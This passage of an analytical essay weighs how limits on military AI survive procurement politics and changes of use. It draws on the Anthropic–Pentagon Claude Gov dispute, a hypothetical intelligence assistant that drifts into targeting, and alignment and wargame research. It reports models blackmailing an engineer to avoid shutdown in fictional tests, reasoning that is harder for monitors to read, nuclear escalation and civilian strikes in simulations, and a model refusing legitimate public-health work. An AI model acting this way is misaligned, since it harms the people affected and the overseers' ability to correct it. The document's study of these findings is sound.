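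A supplier could not, for example, keep a remote switch to turn off a targeting program, or install an update without government approval. Neither rule would have changed much for Claude Gov, since Anthropic had no such access. The rules matter more for a supplier that runs filters on its own servers, because a filter that blocks a request prevents use. The wording leaves unclear whether the government can approve such a filter in advance, or whether approval only matters for modifications.

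As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days.

This passage does not mention usage limits, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads it as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Given the timing, that is probably what the White House intended. On a stricter reading, a supplier could still ask for a contractual promise, because a promise does not give the company the "capability" to prevent anything. Few suppliers are likely to test that reading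 with a large contract at stake.

The memorandum also orders agencies to adopt models from several suppliers faster. That may weaken suppliers' limits more than the threat of termination does, because an agency with three working models loses little by dropping one.

### Four places for a limit

A supplier can put a limit in the contract, its usage policy, filters around the model, or the model's training. That choice affects what happens to the limit after delivery.

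| Place | Claude Gov | Who can remove it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Two prohibited uses | Both parties by agreement, or the government by ending the contract |
| Usage policy | Written by Anthropic, accepted by the companies that supply the Pentagon | The supplier, though users can ignore it |
| Filters | Monitoring only, with no power to block | Whoever runs the servers |
| Training | Done before delivery | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |

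For Claude Gov the first two were nearly the same, because the policy bound the Pentagon only through contracts. Lin describes it as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. If a unit had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the company might have learned of it from the newspapers. It could then have sued or refused to supply the next version. Such a limit works rather like doctrine, since it depends on the user's willingness to follow it.

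Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI's filters could do more than that monitor as long as OpenAI runs them. If the Pentagon moved OpenAI's model to its own servers, Pentagon staff or contractors could presumably switch the filters off.

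Training is the hardest limit for a customer to undo. An installed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some requests it made for legitimate work, and Anthropic and its partners had to resolve the problem. It is unclear from the record whether training or a filter caused the refusals, but either way the agency needed the supplier's help. An army would find that dependence much harder to accept during a battle.

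Nobody has shown that Claude Gov's training enforced the two limits. Fortune reported in February that Anthropic had built safeguards into its models as well as its contract terms. Lin's account is better evidence about Claude Gov because it draws on a sworn declaration by the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, but Lin states only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial models' protections. The Pentagon therefore spent months fighting limits that it could have broken without Anthropic noticing. It then won in the D.C. Circuit partly because of what Anthropic might do when training its models.

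### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Supplier limits also pose a practical problem, because a headquarters may combine software from a dozen suppliers, and its staff could hardly keep track of a dozen sets of rules during an attack.

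Michael made the most worrying specific claim. He stated under oath that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is true, the objection is serious, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's approval. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions, and Amodei denies that it ever wanted one.

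Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. In a 15 January email, Amodei based the proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and deferred to the Pentagon on how to run operations. Makers of ordinary weapons also tell customers what their products cannot safely do. The Pentagon has its own testers, but they did not train the model and may not know where to look for its weaknesses.

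This supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. A limit based on unreliability should end when the model becomes reliable, and Amodei accepts that it might. Tying the limit to test results would fit that reasoning better than a flat ban, and would give the Pentagon a way to get it lifted. The surveillance limit rests mainly on values and on gaps in the law. It may well be right, but elected legislators have a better claim than a company to close those gaps for everyone.

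Congress has not yet written such limits into law, and "any lawful use" leaves the executive to interpret the law in the meantime, mostly in secret. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that NSPM-11 settles who controls an installed system but not who has the authority to decide what it may do. He thinks that authority belongs with Congress. Several senators introduced bills on the subject in June. The Senate committee's draft defence bill borrowed from some of them, but Liang found it less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

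It also matters whether a company is refusing to sell or trying to control what it has already sold. A refusal to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could have accepted and still obtained its "any lawful use" clause from that supplier. The threat to take Claude under the Defense Production Act is hard to defend on grounds of democratic control alone, because carrying it out would have forced a company to supply a product for uses it considered unsafe.

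How much a supplier can insist on probably depends on how good its rivals are. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and in February that was true enough to make the ban workable. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos within two months of Trump's ban, which suggests that a company well ahead of the others would be in a stronger position. But Lin had by then suspended the ban, and the model was for defending computer networks, which neither limit restricted.

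## What can be fixed in a system before it is fielded?

The Pentagon got rid of Anthropic's limits by ordering Claude off its systems. An armed force may be slower to discard limits it has chosen for itself, and engineers can build some of those limits into a system before any unit receives it. An alignment constraint is any limit meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within intended bounds, whether it is set through training, software, the interface or the terms of use. Older weapons give some idea of which constraints would last.

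### Four tests for a constraint

Judging by the rules on bullets, gas, bombing and submarines, a constraint has a better chance of surviving a war if:

- It costs the user little. Armies could do without explosive bullets, but a submarine that obeyed the 1930 treaty had to surface in front of a ship that might be armed.
- The user wants it anyway. Neither the British nor the German army was keen on gas.
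- Removing it takes effort. Admiral Stark set aside the submarine rule with one order, whereas a soldier with a locked nuclear weapon needs the code.
- Somebody can see a breach.

Visibility has the weakest historical support, since submarines went on sinking merchant ships without warning even though everyone knew about it. It belongs on the list because fear of retaliation, which probably helped to restrain the use of gas, does little to restrain the use of software. An enemy that would notice a gas attack will not notice that a headquarters has cut its review time from two minutes to twenty seconds, so any objection has to come from someone on the same side who can read the records.

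The burden a limit puts on users and whether they want it probably matter most, because a limit that users want hardly needs protection against removal. Once fighting makes the limit a serious hindrance, it also matters how hard it is to remove and how visible its removal would be. These factors are unlikely to keep the limit in place for long, but they can force someone senior to decide openly to drop it.

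### Five kinds of constraint

The ratings in this table are rough, and most depend on the kind of war.

| Constraint | Cost to the user | Does the user want it? | Effort to remove | Can anyone see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Low in defence, higher when the front is moving | Usually | Minutes for a setting, a redesign for a physical limit | Mostly |
| Trained behaviour | Low for reporting doubt, high for refusing | Doubt yes, refusal seldom | Retraining or a new model, sometimes just a new prompt | Only by testing |
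| Interface defaults, such as a minimum review time | Rises with the number of targets | Not in a rush | One setting | Yes, in the logs |
| Logs and a means of stopping | Low, unless the enemy jams the radio | Mostly | Little for logs, more for a stop control | Yes |
| Triggers for a new review | Delay | Seldom | None, if nobody reports the change | Seldom |

Limits on where and when a weapon can operate work best. Commanders have their own reasons to want them, because a drone that wanders may attack their own troops, and a wreck thirty kilometres outside the permitted area is hard to explain. Limits on target type are less reliable, since they depend on the software recognising the target correctly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained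 in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It adds that engineers who keep tuning a weapon for one environment can make it worse in untested ones. A drone set to attack only tanks could therefore attack tractors, even though its setting had not changed.

A minimum review time is least likely to hold when it is most needed, because it limits how many strikes a busy headquarters can carry out. The means of stopping a weapon has a similar weakness because it needs a radio link. Russian engineers apparently left that link out of the V2U drone when jamming made it unreliable. That omission, at least, could be detected, because the wrecks had no modems.

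Triggers for a new review are the only constraint in the table designed for a system whose job changes, though they look weak there. Directive 3000.09 has one, but its wording is loose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a more definite test, under which a system would get extra oversight if it needs machine learning to work, with the risks this brings, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. Their test covers software that only advises, which the directive may not cover.

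### When a summariser becomes a targeting tool

Suppose a divisional headquarters receives an assistant, built on a language model, to summarise intelligence reports. It arrives in January with five constraints:

- It reads only reports from the division's own sector, less than 72 hours old.
- Its makers have trained it to flag any claim that rests on a single source.
- Before forwarding a summary, an analyst has to open at least one of the original reports.
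- The assistant logs every request and answer, and the duty officer can switch it off.
- The headquarters must ask for a new review before connecting it to any other system.

In March, during a busy week, an analyst asks the assistant which sites in the day's reports are worth attacking and copies the answer into the target list. The answer is useful, and within a month the whole shift works this way. In June the headquarters connects the assistant to the target list so that it can rank about 300 proposed targets every hour.

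| Constraint | Summarising (January) | Nominating (March) | Ranking (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector and age of reports | Applies | Applies to what it reads, not to what it proposes | Lifted, because many target files are years old |
| Flagging single sources | Applies | May not appear in a bare list of sites | No place for it in a ranking |
| Opening an original report | Applies | One report opened for thirty sites | Gone, because nobody forwards a summary |
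| Log and off switch | Applies | Log shows the new use, but switching off leaves the sites on the list | Both work, but officers now depend on the ranking |
| Review before connection | Not needed yet | Not triggered by copying text | Triggered |

In March the assistant starts nominating targets, and most of the protection is lost, although nobody has changed the software or broken an order. The review doesn't come until June. The rule for summaries was set before the assistant was used for them, and it held, but nominations began before there was a rule for them.

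Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes software that helps officers see the battlefield from software that proposes what to do. The assistant moves from the first kind to the second in March. Drinkall also borrows a term from a US standards agency, "deployment bias", for what happens when people use a model in ways its developers did not intend.

Under the criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, the assistant would need a review in March, because by then it is advising on lethal force. Someone would still have to notice that its use had changed. A simple program could help by searching the logs for questions about targets and alerting an officer outside the division.

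A more durable remedy is to put the constraint on the target list itself. No building could be added without a recent satellite picture, whether an analyst, this assistant or its replacement had proposed it. The limit would then still apply if somebody found a new use for an old program. American engineers did something similar when they fitted locks to nuclear bombs rather than to the aircraft that carried them.

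### Does trained behaviour carry over?

Trained behaviour is the only one of the five constraints that might follow the assistant into its new job without anyone planning for it. The best evidence on this comes from civilian research. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional tests that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that gaps in the safety training largely caused this behaviour. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, and good behaviour learned there did not reliably carry over when the model had tools and a task. The invented assistant goes through much the same change, from conversation to tasks with tools, between January and June.

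They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests:

- About 10,000 cases resembling the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, cut the rate only to 15 per cent.
- Similar cases in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1 per cent.
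- Conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma did as well as that largest set with one twenty-eighth of the text.

Training on the advice-giving conversations also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour, but training on cases that resembled the tests did not. Kutasov and colleagues consider the latter risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere. An army that gives suppliers its acceptance test in advance could end up with a model that passes the test but performs poorly in situations the test doesn't cover.

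In a variant of one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Armed forces tend to name their own systems, so it may be worth checking for this effect before renaming an assistant. None of the tests was military, though, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that they cover every situation in which a model might do harm.

Seven months later, their colleague Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, which describes what careful training can achieve rather than what training often does.

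Results from elsewhere are mixed too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AIs still helped after later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results with different documents. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after later training. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly.

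OpenAI had more success rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, which improved behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced that result on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

A buyer can't tell from the outside which kind of training a model has had, so it is safest to assume that a behavior such as reporting uncertainty has to be tested again for each new job. Nobody can order that test without knowing that the job has changed.

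### Language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises show how much a model's behaviour can shift with the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model made a concession, even when losing.

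GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time in games with a deadline, but only 17 per cent of the time in games without one. It lost every open-ended game against another model. Testers who had tried only the open-ended games would have approved it as restrained, even though a targeting cell in wartime constantly works to deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details may have contributed. The game also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened that way.

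Models answer much more cautiously when they are asked single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models thousands of variations of 151 scenarios, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although threats were more common.

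The length of the games explains part of the gap. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 per cent of sixteen-turn games, and games in Payne's tournament averaged roughly sixteen turns. That is still far below 64 per cent, and the rest of the gap presumably comes from facing an opponent who escalates and from having a game to win.

Jensen and colleagues also found patterns that bear on a change of use:

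- All five runs of the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time in the crisis scenarios. In 24 per cent of cases a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.
- The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect the two countries' actual policies.
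- Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. A good result on one task says little about the task next to it.

Drinkall studied targeting rather than nuclear decisions, in 90 simulated conflicts with three older models. All three models attacked civilian objects. The average score for the civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 early in a simulation to 27.7 late, so a short test would have missed some of that harm. Llama 3.1 chose 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The White House's push for several suppliers makes it easier for an agency to swap one model for another, and a swap between these two would change the rate of civilian strikes nearly fourfold even if the rules stayed the same.

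Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think findings that language models escalate in wargames have caused too much alarm. They reran part of an earlier wargame, in which a small model from the French company Mistral played eight countries for fourteen days. When they added fewer than fifty words telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Changing a setting to make its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

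Changing the prompt and the randomness setting is useful for a headquarters that wants restraint, though the evidence comes from one model, with ten runs for each change, and nobody measured whether the countries still achieved their aims. These changes are a weak constraint, however, because the user controls both the prompt and the setting. A staff officer who finds the advice too timid can easily delete the fifty words that somebody else added to the prompt.

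All of these simulations used models that suppliers have since replaced, and games differ from work in a real headquarters. It is also unclear how people would have done in the same games. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) says that systematic comparisons in realistic simulations are still scarce. The evidence for instability is stronger than the evidence that models are more aggressive than generals.

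### The case for waiting

People who write limits early may misjudge the technology, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. A sensible official in 2025 might have required every military assistant to write out its reasoning so that officers could check it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Headquarters would still be following the rule, but their logs would show less of how the model reached its answers. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which a rule written in 2025 would probably not have mentioned.

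Delay also has drawbacks. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. It estimates that a strike with a single first-person-view drone can take three to six people, all of them targets for the enemy. An army that waits for perfect rules may lose soldiers in the meantime.

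People also cannot write good limits without seeing the system in use. In the hypothetical headquarters, for example, nobody in January had thought of copying a list into another program.

These are good arguments against fixing everything at the start, but they do not justify fielding a system with no limits. CSIS itself proposes a form of staged fielding, in which the learning happens in exercises that the United States controls. It would put the software into training from the first day, so that doctrine develops alongside it, and analyse each mission as the machines gradually get more freedom.

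### Stages, expiry dates and reviews

In staged fielding, a military gives a system a new use only after it has performed well in the previous one. The assistant might summarise for six months, then nominate targets in exercises, then nominate only vehicles in open country, with officers checking every nomination. If they find no serious errors in 300 nominations, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1 in 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 nominations without finding a serious error, which would take sixty days at fifty a day. Strictly, they would have to restart the count with each new version of the model.

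The cases also have to resemble the next stage. GPT-5.2's record in Payne's games suggests that three thousand unhurried nominations would be poor evidence of how a system performs under a deadline. Armies can imitate a deadline in an exercise fairly easily, but it is much harder to imitate an enemy who is trying to deceive the software.

Expiry dates deal with rules that have aged badly, but their effect depends on whether the rule is a prohibition or a permission. When a prohibition expires, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did, the weapon becomes allowed unless the ban is renewed. Putting the expiry date on a permission makes restraint the default. For example, a ministry could allow the assistant to nominate targets for one year, after which that function would stop unless an official renewed it. If the ministry held the software key itself, a supplier would not gain the kind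 of off switch that the White House has forbidden.

A scheduled review is weaker than a permission that expires, because missing the review has no effect on users. When the Pentagon apparently missed its September deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, the old text stayed in force and no unit had to change anything. If permission to use the software had depended on that deadline, every command using the software would have pressed the Pentagon to finish.

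They would also have been pressing it to approve, and in wartime most renewals would probably be rushed. A division should not lose a tool in the middle of a battle because a form is late. A senior commander could be allowed to extend the permission for thirty days, provided the extension was recorded with a name and the recent logs. This would be a modest obstacle, but larger than the one the analyst faced in March.
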